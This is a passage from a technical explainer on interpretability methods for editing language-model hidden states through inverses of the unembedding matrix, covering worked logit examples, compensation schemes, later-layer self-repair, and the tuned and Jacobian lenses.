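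Truncation is a cruder method that uses $1/s$ for singular values above a cut-off and zero for the rest. The transpose $W_U^T$ has $g(s) = s$, so it takes its largest steps where $W_U$ is strongest. It gives the direction in which a small step reduces the squared logit error fastest, so it is the first step of gradient descent towards the least-squares solution, though it isn't really an inverse. The table compares the four maps for a strong direction and a weak one. The achieved share is the fraction of the requested pattern that appears when the researcher reads the edited state again.

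| Map | $g(s)$ | Step at $s=10$ | Step at $s=0.1$ | Achieved at $s=10$ | Achieved at $s=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-inverse | $1/s$ | 0.1 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Ridge, $\lambda=1$ | $s/(s^2+\lambda)$ | 0.099 | 0.099 | 99% | 1% |
| Truncated, cut-off 1 | $1/s$ or 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Transpose | $s$ | 10 | 0.1 | 10,000% | 1% |

The transpose overshoots a hundredfold in the strong direction, so researchers who use it have to set the edit's size separately. With a tiny $\lambda$, ridge is almost the pseudo-inverse. As $\lambda$ grows, $\lambda I$ dominates $W_U W_U^T$, so the inverse approaches $I/\lambda$ and $\Delta h$ approaches $\Delta v\, W_U^T/\lambda$, a short step in the direction of the transpose.

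In the three-token example, the singular values are $\sqrt3$ for the hidden-state direction $(1,1)$ and 1 for the direction $(1,-1)$. The request to lower token 3 by 2 gave $\Delta h = (-\tfrac23,-\tfrac23)$ under the pseudo-inverse. With $\lambda = 1$, ridge gives

$$\Delta h = (-2,-2)\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac12\right),$$

and the logits become $(1.5,\ 0.5,\ 2)$. Token 3 falls by 1 instead of $\tfrac43$, and the other two fall by $\tfrac12$ instead of $\tfrac23$. The side effects have shrunk in the same proportion as the intended effect, because this request happens to lie entirely along one singular direction. The researcher would have got the same edit from the pseudo-inverse by asking for a drop of 1.5.

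Damping helps only when it changes the direction of the edit. We can see this only with a request that mixes strong and weak directions, such as lowering token 1's logit. For a drop of any size, the hidden-state change is proportional to $(-2,1)$ under the pseudo-inverse, $(-3,1)$ under ridge with $\lambda = 1$, and $(-1,0)$ under the transpose.

### Edits that hit the target exactly

To compare maps fairly, we should scale each one to change the target token's logit by the same amount. Otherwise, the map with the weakest effect will appear to have the smallest side effects. We have already seen two edits that change token $j$'s logit by exactly $c$: the shortest hidden-state change, $c\,w_j^T/\|w_j\|^2$, and the least-squares edit scaled up by $1/P_{jj}$, which has the smallest squared side effects.

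Ridge interpolates between them. Minimising $\|\Delta h\,W_U\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta h\|^2$ subject to $\Delta h\, w_j = c$ gives an edit proportional to $w_j^T(W_U W_U^T+\lambda I)^{-1}$, which is the ridge direction. So no edit that hits the target exactly can have both smaller side effects and a shorter length than a ridge edit rescaled to hit the same target.

| Lowering token 1 by exactly 1 | $\Delta h$ | Logit changes | Squared side effects | Squared length |
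|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares direction | $(-1, \tfrac12)$ | $(-1, +\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 1$ | $(-1, \tfrac13)$ | $(-1, +\tfrac13, -\tfrac23)$ | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Shortest change | $(-1, 0)$ | $(-1, 0, -1)$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Truncated to the strongest direction | $(-1, -1)$ | $(-1, -1, -2)$ | 5.00 | 2.00 |

The ridge edit here is noticeably shorter and loses very little accuracy. Truncation does worst on both measures. It keeps only the direction that tokens 1 and 2 share, so the edit can't lower token 1's logit without lowering token 2's equally and token 3's twice as much. Keeping one direction out of two is extreme, and a real model would lose far less, but the same problem affects any token that differs from its neighbours mainly in the discarded directions. Truncation makes the raw edit shorter, but a researcher who then increases its strength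 to get the desired effect may end up with a longer edit and more side effects than the plain pseudo-inverse would have given.

The shortest change can also shift all the logits in the same direction, which weakens the edit. Using it to lower token 3's logit by exactly 2 moves the logits from $(2,1,3)$ to $(1,0,1)$, so token 3 drops by only 1 relative to the other two tokens. If the columns of $W_U$ have a large component in common, a similar shift will weaken every edit unless the researcher centres the columns first.

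The least-squares direction has a counterpart in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Park, Choe and Veitch on how models represent concepts. Bhalla and colleagues cite it in defence of interventions like theirs. The paper proposes a "causal inner product", which measures angles so that concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the gender it refers to, should be at right angles. In practice, it computes the product of two unembedding vectors as $w_i^T C^{-1} w_j$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the columns of $W_U$.

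This product has a direct meaning for logit edits. If the columns are centred, $W_U W_U^T$ equals $V$ times $C$, and so

$$w_i^T C^{-1} w_j = V\,P_{ij} .$$

A least-squares edit of token $j$'s logit leaves token $i$'s logit unchanged exactly when the two tokens are orthogonal under the causal inner product. This makes the least-squares direction preferable to a plain step along $w_j$ if the aim is to change one concept without changing unrelated ones. However, the covariance counts every token in the vocabulary once, so a rare fragment of a foreign word is weighted as heavily as "the". The argument also covers only logits at the edited layer and doesn't guarantee anything about later layers.

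Protecting the later layers would require information about ordinary hidden states, which $W_U$ doesn't contain. One could collect hidden states at the chosen layer from a large sample of text, compute their covariance $K$, and replace the ridge penalty $\|\Delta h\|^2$ with $\Delta h\,K^{-1}\Delta h^T$. This would penalize steps more heavily along directions in which hidden states hardly vary than along those in which they normally vary. Li and colleagues' formula for logit edits has no such term, but they do something similar elsewhere in their paper. When they rewrite an attention matrix to correct a model's wrong answers, they use the covariance of that matrix's inputs, estimated from Wikipedia text, to preserve its behaviour on ordinary inputs.

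There is no general rule for choosing $\lambda$ or the strength of an edit. When Bhalla and colleagues kept $\alpha$ fixed across the layers of GPT-2 small, the relative size of the hidden-state change varied from layer to layer. To compare layers, it is therefore better to fix the achieved logit change, or the relative length of $\Delta h$, and adjust the strength to match. The logit criterion also doesn't determine which map works best. When Li and colleagues injected bridge entities rather than removing them, the transpose always worked better than the pseudo-inverse, even though it is the poorer inverse.

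### The re-check

Li and colleagues use a second edit to repair one specific side effect, a drop in the final answer's probability at the edited layer:

1. Compute the edited state, $h^* = h + \Delta v\,W_U^{+}$.
2. Read its logits $h^* W_U$ and see whether the final answer has become less likely.
3. If it has, request a change of $v_j - (h^*W_U)_j$ for each token $j$ of the answer, which would return its logit to the old value, and a change of zero for all other tokens.
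4. Map this request through the same inverse and add the result to $h^*$.

If the combined edit doesn't change the answer's logit at the edited layer, it directly affects the answer's output logit only through the final normalisation. Any other change in that logit is indirect.

The off-diagonal entries of $P$ can also cause the drop that Li and colleagues attribute to numerical error, and their effect is probably much larger. In LLaMA-2-7B, Bhalla and colleagues mapped an unedited list of logits back with an error of 0.005%. If logits are off by the same proportion, a logit of 10 is wrong by 0.0005. A requested drop of 10 in the logit of a token with average leverage shifts a typical unrelated token's logit by about 0.02, some forty times as much, and a related token's by more. The two teams' numerical settings may differ, so this comparison is rough. Computing the inverse in double precision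 would be an easy test, since Zhaoyi-Li21's repository, *Understanding and Patching Compositional Multihop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, includes the intervention script. If the answer's logit still drops, rounding is not the cause.

The source of the error matters because the projection also weakens the repair. If the answer is a single token $a$ that has lost an amount $r$, requesting a change of $r$ in the second edit restores only $r\,P_{aa}$. With average leverage in LLaMA-2-7B, that is 12.8% of the loss, so about 87% remains after one pass. Each further pass would shrink the remainder by the same factor, and it would take 17 passes in total to bring it below a tenth of the original loss. Dividing the requested change by $P_{aa}$ would restore the full amount in one pass.

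The three-token example has higher leverages, so the repair works better there. Let token 3 be the bridge entity and token 1 the final answer. The first edit changes the logits from $(2,1,3)$ to $(\tfrac43,\tfrac13,\tfrac53)$, and token 1 loses $\tfrac23$. Requesting $+\tfrac23$ for token 1 alone gives

$$\Delta h = \tfrac23\cdot\left(\tfrac23,\,-\tfrac13\right) = \left(\tfrac49,\,-\tfrac29\right),$$

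and the logits become $(\tfrac{16}{9},\tfrac19,\tfrac{17}{9})$. Token 1 has recovered two-thirds of its loss. Token 3 has risen by $\tfrac29$, which undoes a sixth of the suppression that the experiment depends on, and token 2 has fallen further. Repeating the repair until token 1 is back at 2 ends at the logits $(2,0,2)$. A quarter of the original suppression has then disappeared.

A cleaner method imposes both conditions together: the bridge entity must fall by $c$, and the answer must not move. For one token each, this means finding two requests $r_b$ and $r_a$ that satisfy

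$$P_{bb}\,r_b + P_{ab}\,r_a = c, \qquad P_{ab}\,r_b + P_{aa}\,r_a = 0 .$$

In the example with $c = -2$, the solution is to request $-4$ for token 3 and $+2$ for token 1, which gives $\Delta h = (0,-2)$ and logits of $(2,-1,1)$. Both conditions hold exactly, but the logit of token 2, which neither condition protects, falls by 2. In a real model this side effect would be spread over tens of thousands of tokens, but it would not vanish. The more similar the bridge entity's column is to the answer's, the larger the requests must be.

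Restoring a logit is also different from restoring a probability. In the example, the first edit lowers token 1's logit but raises its probability from 24% to 36%, because token 3's logit falls further. A check based on probability would not trigger a repair, and restoring the logit would raise the probability again, to 43%. Li and colleagues describe checking the probability but repairing the logit. In the middle layers of a real model, the bridge entity has a small share of the total probability, so the difference between restoring its logit and restoring its probability will usually be smaller than in this example.

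Their rules can also conflict when the two names share a token, because the repair then targets the old logit of a token that the first edit was meant to suppress. As a result, the shared tokens are suppressed less than the rest.

### Holding the answer's probability fixed

Zhang and colleagues compensate for the same problem with a different formula. In their appendix, they argue that a minimum-norm method, which picks the shortest possible solution, works well when there are fewer equations than unknowns. The request in their main text has more equations than unknowns, so the argument applies only after they drop every requirement except those on the bridge entity and the answer. For single-token names, that leaves two equations and none that protect other tokens.

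For a bridge token $j$ and an answer token $k$, the edit is

$$\Delta h = -\,\frac{v_j - v_{\min}}{\|w_j\|^2}\,w_j^T \;+\; \alpha\,\frac{v_k - v_{\min}}{\|w_j\|^2}\,w_k^T ,$$

where $v_{\min}$ is the smallest logit in the list and $\alpha$, unrelated to the multiplier that Bhalla and colleagues use, controls the compensation. The first term lowers the bridge token to the minimum. The second pushes the hidden state back towards the answer.

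The first minus sign corrects the printed formula. The stated purpose leaves little doubt that Zhang and colleagues intended a minus sign, but it doesn't show which sign their experiment used. The second term also divides by the length of the bridge token's column, where one would expect the length of the answer token's column. This may be a mistake, but it does no harm because $\alpha$ rescales the term.

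To find $\alpha$, they define

$$f(\alpha) = P(h^*, k) - P(h, k) ,$$

the change in the answer's probability after the combined edit, and search for the point where it is zero. They state that $f$ increases steadily between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, which allows a bisection search. Try the midpoint; if the answer's probability is too low, continue in the upper half of the interval, and otherwise in the lower half. Ten rounds narrow $\alpha$ down to within 0.001. Unlike the single pass in the re-check, this continues until the answer's probability is back where it started, up to a chosen tolerance.

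To guarantee that the search succeeds, the function must be negative at 0 and positive at 1, as well as steadily increasing. The first term must therefore have lowered the answer's probability. In the three-token example, suppressing token 3 with the shortest change gives logits of $(1,0,1)$ and instead raises token 1's probability from 24% to 42%. To bring it back down, $\alpha$ would have to be about $-3.5$, well outside the interval.

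Nor does $f$ always increase. Moving the hidden state along $w_k$ raises the log-probability of token $k$ at a rate of

$$\|w_k\|^2 - \sum_i p_i\, w_i \cdot w_k .$$

This is negative if likely tokens have longer columns that point in nearly the same direction as $w_k$, because the step then raises their logits more than the answer's. This could happen with different spellings of a country's name. Evaluating $f$ at both ends of the interval would catch the missing zero, and plotting it for a few prompts would show whether it is reasonable to assume that $f$ increases steadily.

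The formula for $f$ does not specify the layer at which to read the probability. It can hardly be the output, because Zhang and colleagues measure the edit's effect there, and the search would have set that effect to zero. They report clear effects, so they presumably hold the lens probability fixed at the edited layer.

That kind of circularity is harder to rule out in a companion experiment, which edits the output of a single MLP and measures the change in the answer's probability at the same layer, read from the MLP's output. As described, the measurement involves no later computation, so the measured drop would be only a side effect of the edit, and perfect compensation would reduce it to zero. However, a figure caption in the appendix mentions the MLP's input instead. Editing the input would make much more sense, since the MLP would then compute its output from the edited state.

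### What compensation can hide

A compensating edit injects the answer by moving the hidden state towards the answer's column, and later layers process that addition. Suppose LLaMA-2 needs "King" at layer 17 to arrive at "American". Suppressing "King" should then make "American" less likely, but if the same edit adds a push towards "American", the later layers may amplify the push and the output may barely change. An experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the bridge entity.

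Partly undoing the suppression also makes a null result more likely, so a null result with compensation is weak evidence. Positive results are less vulnerable to these two objections, but they are open to another when the repair is incomplete, as it probably is after a single pass of the re-check, because some of the edit's direct push against the answer remains and will carry through to the output.

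The comparison with random tokens doesn't remove this difficulty. A random token's column is usually almost unrelated to the answer's, so suppressing it barely affects the answer and leaves almost nothing to correct. The control is therefore little more than a suppression, while the bridge entity's edit also includes a correction. Part of any difference between the two could come from that correction, or from damage that remains after it.

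Matching the answer's lens reading also does little to constrain the rest of the hidden state. Any two hidden states whose difference is orthogonal to $w_k$ give the answer the same logit. In LLaMA-2-7B, that leaves 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions free to vary, and changes in any of them can affect the later layers.

Holding a probability fixed also exposes the search for $\alpha$ to the lens's bias towards certain tokens, which Belrose and colleagues measured. Softmax divides by a total over all tokens, and an over-favoured token can dominate that total at a middle layer. If the edit changes that token's logit, the answer's lens probability changes even if the answer's own logit doesn't, and the search will compensate for a change that has no bearing on the model's eventual answer. The difference in logits between the answer and a few plausible rivals, such as "American" against "British"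 and "Canadian", would be steadier to hold constant.

A researcher can measure most of these effects directly. Adding the compensating vector without suppression shows how much it raises the answer at the output. Adding a vector of the same size and direction to the control runs makes the two groups comparable. It would also help to publish the results with and without compensation, along with the logits of the bridge entity and the answer after the last edit. If the answer falls in both versions, and by more than its logit at the edited layer can account for, the compensation did not produce the result.

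## What later layers do with the edit

Suppose a researcher lowers the logit of "King" after layer 17 of LLaMA-2-7B, and the probability of "American" falls at the output. The hidden-state change $\Delta h$ can cause that fall directly, along the residual stream, or indirectly, through the later layers. Only the indirect effect helps show whether the model used "King" to find the nationality.

### Measuring the two routes

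Let $u_a$ be the answer's column of $\widetilde W$, the unembedding matrix with the linear parts of the final normalisation folded in. Let $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ be the scale of the last hidden state without and with the edit, and $h'_L$ the last hidden state of the edited run. As before, $F_k$ and $F'_k$ are what layer $k$ adds in the two runs. The answer's logit then changes by

$$\frac{\Delta h\,u_a}{\sigma} \;+\; \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\frac{(F'_k-F_k)\,u_a}{\sigma} \;+\; h'_L u_a\left(\frac{1}{\sigma'}-\frac{1}{\sigma}\right).$$

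The first two terms are the direct and indirect effects, now with the final scale included. The last term is the rescaling that occurs when the edit changes the length of the final hidden state.

McGrath and colleagues define the effects by what the experimenter holds fixed. For a logit edit, their definitions translate into four runs:

1. Run the model without the edit and store the output of every later attention and MLP layer.
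2. Run it with the edit. The change in the answer's logit is the total effect.
3. Run it with the edit again, but overwrite each later output with the value from run 1. Only the direct effect remains.
4. Run it without the edit, but insert the later outputs from run 2. This gives the indirect effect.

If $\sigma$ stays fixed at its value from run 1, the effects in runs 3 and 4 add up exactly to the total. The sum over $k$ also shows which layers responded. Freezing only the attention outputs and letting the MLPs recompute tests whether the response came through attention.

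A drop in the answer's probability can't replace these measurements. In each row below, "American" starts at 60% and ends at 25%:

| What happened | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Shift in all other logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit pushed the answer down itself | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Later layers needed "King" | −0.1 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Later layers undid half of a direct push | −3.0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Rival answers rose | 0 | 0 | +1.5 |

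Compensating for the answer's logit at the edited layer removes most of the direct effect. Editing at a different token position also removes it, because information crosses between positions only through attention. An edit at the word "Misery" has no direct effect on the prediction made after "is", so any change in the answer must have passed through later layers. Those layers could still be copying an accidental push towards or against "American", so this doesn't completely rule out side effects.

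### Why an edit fades

In GPT-2, Llama and most other current models, each layer normalises its input before processing it. The residual stream usually grows with depth while $\Delta h$ keeps its length, so normalisation weakens the edit at each later layer, just as it weakens the edit's direct effect on the output.

Later layers can also work against an edit. The best-known evidence is McGrath and colleagues' 2023 study of Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer DeepMind model, which removed the contributions of single layers. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with the same layer's output on 15 other prompts, one at a time, and tracked the logit of the model's top answer. For most prompts and layers, this lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect on it. Without compensation by later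 layers, the drop would have been at least as large as the direct effect, and larger if later layers depended on the removed one.

McGrath and colleagues traced the missing loss to two responses. In their worked examples, a later attention layer increased its own contribution to the answer's logit, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less when the answer had lost support. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit to the removed direct effect explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response at that layer came from the MLPs, so the strongest statistical result concerns weakened suppression more than compensation by other attention heads.

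The 70% figure doesn't transfer directly to logit edits, which change a chosen direction instead of deleting a layer's output. If it roughly held, a direct push of 2 against the answer would shrink to 0.6 by the output. The experiment also concerns only the answer's own logit, so it doesn't show whether later layers restore a suppressed bridge entity in the same way.

Removing an early layer, by contrast, had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, so there was little direct contribution to restore. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), which skips, repeats and swaps layers in transformers for tabular data, similarly finds that performance usually doesn't recover from early-layer interventions in one of its models, TabPFN(2.5).

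### Repair that was there all along

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes that some later components always oppose a signal in proportion to its strength. Weakening the signal therefore weakens the opposition, which looks like "self-repair" to anyone who only compares the network before and after. This explanation is simpler than the one the term suggests, in which the network detects damage and switches on a backup.

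They tested this on four instruction-tuned models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict, and set them to a range of values on a scale $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ the neuron keeps its normal value, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it takes the value from the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the correct verdict and fitted a straight line:

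$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda .$$

A component with $\text{own}_r=0.5$ and $\gamma_r=-1$ lowers the correct verdict by 0.5 in the normal run and raises it by 0.5 at $\lambda=0$. An ordinary ablation would show a gain of 1, which could be mistaken for a rescue even though the component followed the same rule throughout. A backup that switched on only after damage would instead give a flat line followed by a rise.

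Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 passed it on, though Ahmad and colleagues caution that this ratio depends on how they picked the components. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the responses at the half-way values with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In earlier work, Rushing and Nanda had attributed part of self-repair to the final normalisation, which scales up what remains when something is removed. This scaling explained at most 4.5% in the components that Ahmad and colleagues audited.

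The scale is useful for logit edits because "set the logit to the minimum" does not specify how strong the edit is. Suppose "King" has a logit of 8 at the edited layer and averages 2 on unrelated prompts, and the smallest logit in the list is −4. If 8 counts as $\lambda=1$ and 2 as $\lambda=0$, the target is $\lambda=-1$, a full reversal. With the average leverage in LLaMA-2-7B, however, the logit falls only to about 6.5, which is $\lambda\approx0.74$. Scaling the edit to several values and plotting the answer's logit against the achieved $\lambda$ would be much more informative than one edit of unknown strength. The straight line held only within the natural range, from 1 to −1, and the response levelled off beyond full reversal.

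The next layer may partly cancel an edit. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens of text. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, their cosine similarity averaged about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4, mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers. It should be near zero or positive if each layer only built on the one before. If two adjacent vectors have equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. Vectors from layers further apart did not point in opposing directions on average.

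The layer after an edit receives only the sum of $\Delta h$ and the previous layer's output, so it cannot separate the two. Patrawala and colleagues report that the next layer's correction scales roughly linearly with the strength of the output it receives, and they suggest that this is why steering often requires very large edits. They also find that the correction fully cancels some directions, reinforces a smaller set and leaves others unchanged. Nobody seems to have checked which group the pseudo-inverse directions of $W_U$ fall into. The effect is absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so the same logit edit could fade at different rates in different models.

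The choice of control depends on whether later layers compensate for the content of an edit or only for its size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block with random disturbances of the same length, in a vision model that mixes attention with another kind of layer. It finds that the compensation depends on what the block computed. One of its controls flips signs while keeping the magnitude in each channel. A logit edit could be controlled the same way by randomly flipping the signs of the entries of $\Delta h$, which would keep the size of the disturbance in every coordinate but destroy its meaning. The usual control, suppressing a random token, matches neither the size of the edit nor its content.

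### Other positions and repeated edits

An edit at one position leaves every other position unchanged. In the *Misery* prompt, the hidden state at the book's title may also contain "King", and attention in a later layer can copy "King" to the last position after the researcher has removed it there. The bridge entity's score would then rise again a few layers above the edit. The researcher could detect this by reading the score at each later layer of the edited run, and could check whether the signal came from elsewhere in the prompt by freezing the attention outputs.

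Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Emergent World Representations*, which studies a small transformer called Othello-GPT. The model has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 board squares, and it learned to predict legal Othello moves from lists of moves alone. A nonlinear probe could recover the board state from the hidden state with an error rate as low as 1.7%, and the team wanted to know whether the model used that information to choose legal moves.

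They changed the hidden state at the last move by gradient descent until the probe classified one disc as flipped. They expected an edit to a single layer to fail because later layers also use unedited information about the board from earlier moves. So they edited one layer, ran the next, edited its output, and continued to the top layer. In one of their examples, the probe classified the disc as its original colour again at the sixth layer after an edit at the fifth. After several more edits, the change persisted.

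The test used 1,000 positions that can arise in play and 1,000 that can't. For each position, the team counted the illegal moves the model predicted and the legal moves it missed, judging by the edited board. Starting the edit at layer 4 worked best, with an average of 0.12 errors on the possible positions and 0.06 on the impossible ones. Without an edit, the averages were 2.68 and 2.59. The result on the impossible positions is particularly strong because the model can't have memorised responses to positions that never occur.

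Repeating an edit across layers makes it harder to tell what a particular layer carries. If edits from layer 17 upwards change the answer, the model used the information somewhere in that range, but perhaps not at layer 17. Each edit also adds its own direct effect, so small pushes against the answer can add up over fifteen layers. Editing all positions at one layer avoids this accumulation and limits the claim to that layer, though later layers can still recover the entity from other clues.

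### When $W_U$ is the wrong dictionary

All this assumes that the edit removed "King". $W_U$ matches the coordinates of the last layer, but a middle layer may represent the same word along another direction. Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance of hidden states drifts steadily from layer to layer and often changes sharply at the last. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates with very large values appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from there on. A lens that depends on such coordinates will misread the rest of the hidden state.

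In an extreme example using the three-token vocabulary with columns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, the later layers swap the two coordinates of the hidden state. Lowering token 1's logit with the pseudo-inverse of $W_U$ changes the state by $(-2,1)$, and the logit lens shows that logit falling by 2. The swap turns this change into $(1,-2)$, so token 1's final logit rises by 1 and token 2's falls by 2.

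The tuned lens learns a correction of this kind. With $A_\ell$ for its linear map at layer $\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for its offset, the formula is

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LayerNorm}\big[h A_\ell + b_\ell\big]\,W_U .$$

Belrose and colleagues start $A_\ell$ at the identity, which is almost the ordinary logit lens, and train it for 250 steps to match the model's final output distribution while keeping the model frozen.

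Inverting the tuned lens takes one extra step. With the normalisation scale held fixed, a change $\Delta h$ moves the lens logits by $\Delta h A_\ell\widetilde W/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is now the scale of the translated state $hA_\ell+b_\ell$. The offset has no other effect on the change. The least-squares edit is therefore

$$\Delta h = \sigma\,\Delta v\,\big(A_\ell\widetilde W\big)^{+},$$

and if $A_\ell$ is invertible and $\widetilde W$ has full rank, this equals $\sigma\,\Delta v\,\widetilde W^{+}A_\ell^{-1}$. In words, compute the edit as if at the last layer, then translate it back. (Under LayerNorm, where the rank is $d-1$, the shortcut still gives the smallest logit error but not necessarily the shortest edit.) An invertible $A_\ell$ leaves the projection $P$ unchanged, so an average token in LLaMA-2-7B would still achieve only 12.8% of its requested change. The tuned lens changes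 the direction of the edit and does nothing for the shortfall. If $A_\ell$ nearly flattens some directions, its inverse makes the edit very long.

The direct effect doesn't depend on $A_\ell$. The residual stream carries $\Delta h$ forward unchanged, so the direct effect is still $\Delta h\,\widetilde W$ divided by the final scale. In the swapped example, the tuned-lens edit for lowering token 1 is $(1,-2)$, which directly *raises* token 1, so token 1 falls only if the later layers more than offset this. Holding the answer's tuned-lens score constant therefore doesn't cancel the direct effect on the answer, and experimenters need to state which of these two conditions they impose.

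Belrose and colleagues did check whether the directions that matter to the lens also matter to the model. Their causal basis extraction works as follows:

1. Find the direction whose removal changes the lens's output distribution most. Removal here means setting the hidden state's component along it to its average value.
2. Find the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on.
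3. Remove each direction from the model's own hidden states, run the later layers and measure the change in the real output.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. This is good evidence that the lens depends on information that later layers use. But the correlation compares only the size of the changes, so a direction could still move the lens towards "dog" and the model towards "cat". In a separate test on Pythia 160M, replacing the values along the ten most influential directions with values from another text changed the lens and model outputs in more similar ways at later layers. The changes were also somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Neither test used an inverted lens to target a particular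 logit change.

For two-step questions, the training objective is a drawback. Training a lens to predict the final output pushes it toward showing "American" as soon as the hidden state allows it, and leaving out "King".

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a lens built from causal effects instead of predictions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change in the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final hidden state at the same and later positions $t'$, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

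$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t .$$

In row-vector notation, a change $\Delta h$ at layer $\ell$ changes the final hidden state by about $\Delta h J_\ell$ on average. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, converts a hidden state to logits by applying $J_\ell$, then the final normalisation and $W_U$.

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity gives the logit lens, which counts only the direct effect. At $t'=t$, the derivative is the identity plus the response of later layers, and at later positions it is the response alone. So the J-lens adds the average indirect effect, to first order, and includes words the model may produce later. On prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tended to skip those steps and show the output. They still found the logit lens quite useful, though less reliable in early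 layers.

Their main intervention also uses a pseudo-inverse, but a tiny one. Each token has a J-lens vector, its column of $W_U$ carried back through $J_\ell$. To replace "spider" with "ant", put the two tokens' vectors in the rows of a 2-by-$d$ matrix $B$, compute the coordinates $c = hB^{+}$, exchange the two numbers to get $c^{\text{sw}}$, and set

$$h' = h + (c^{\text{sw}} - c)\,B .$$

If the two vectors aren't parallel, this edit achieves the requested coordinates exactly, because it doesn't constrain the other tokens' scores. The part of the hidden state at right angles to both vectors stays the same. Other tokens' scores can still change if their vectors overlap with these two.

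Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After the swap from "spider" to "ant" at every token position, it answered 6. On 50 two-step questions with random replacements from the same category, the answer that fit the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Damage to the hidden states could explain why the right answer became less likely, but it does not readily explain why the model would give the number of legs on an ant.

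The vector for "ant" might already contain a little of "6". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers and compared the depths at which the two swaps worked. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17 percent earlier at the median, so the model seems to use the intermediate before computing the answer. A frozen run would directly measure how much of "6" the vector contains.

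They also froze part of the indirect route. For 90 two-step prompts, they built a second representation of each intermediate without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply it. They split this representation into a combination of a few J-lens vectors, which typically accounted for 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part gave the new answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the intermediate's J-lens coordinates at their normal values, so that later layers could not rewrite the concept there, swapping the remainder gave the new answer in only 6% of trials, so most of its effect had passed through the J-lens directions.

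The same swap can change the model's output in one task and not in another. With a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the question changed the model's answer about a famous author in the passage's language from García Márquez to Hugo. When the model was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote Spanish despite the swap. "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in both tasks, so even a causally derived reading doesn't show that a particular computation uses the word.

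These results come from Anthropic's tests of its own closed models. Most of the swaps cover every position and a band of layers, so they support a claim about a region of the network but can't tie the intermediate to one layer. The lens showed little of interest in the first third of the network, though Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that those layers may contain information the lens can't detect.

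In an independent, informal attempt to reproduce the J-lens on GPT-2, it mostly did worse than the logit lens. Across 60 test prompts, it ranked the model's eventual next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, it ranked the token higher at only one of 23 layers, where the median rank was about 220 for both lenses. The J-lens was also worse at predicting words up to five positions ahead, which is a more serious problem because its average over later positions is supposed to capture those words. Refitting on 150 text sequences instead of 30 didn't help, though the original used 1,000 prompts.

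This failure is a good reason not to assume that the J-lens improves on $W_U$ in small models. But $W_U$ does unusually well in GPT-2, so there was less to correct. Predicting the next token is also a poor test of a method meant to reveal intermediate concepts. In Claude, too, the J-lens predicted almost no next tokens correctly in the early layers. The attempt included no swaps, so the causal results remain untested in GPT-2. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, but a single example can't give a success rate.

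## Removing the intermediate answer in two-step questions

Language models fail about 40% of two-step questions even when they can answer both steps separately, according to a 2023 study by Ofir Press and colleagues. Li and colleagues built on that result by using the logit edit to test whether models rely on the bridge entity to answer such questions.

### The experiment on LLaMA-2 and OpenAlpaca

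Li and colleagues took 1,000 two-step questions from MQuAKE, a collection of multi-step questions about people, places and works. Each item includes the bridge entity (the intermediate answer), the final answer and the two single-step questions. The researchers tested LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers, and OpenAlpaca-3B, a smaller instruction-following model with 26.

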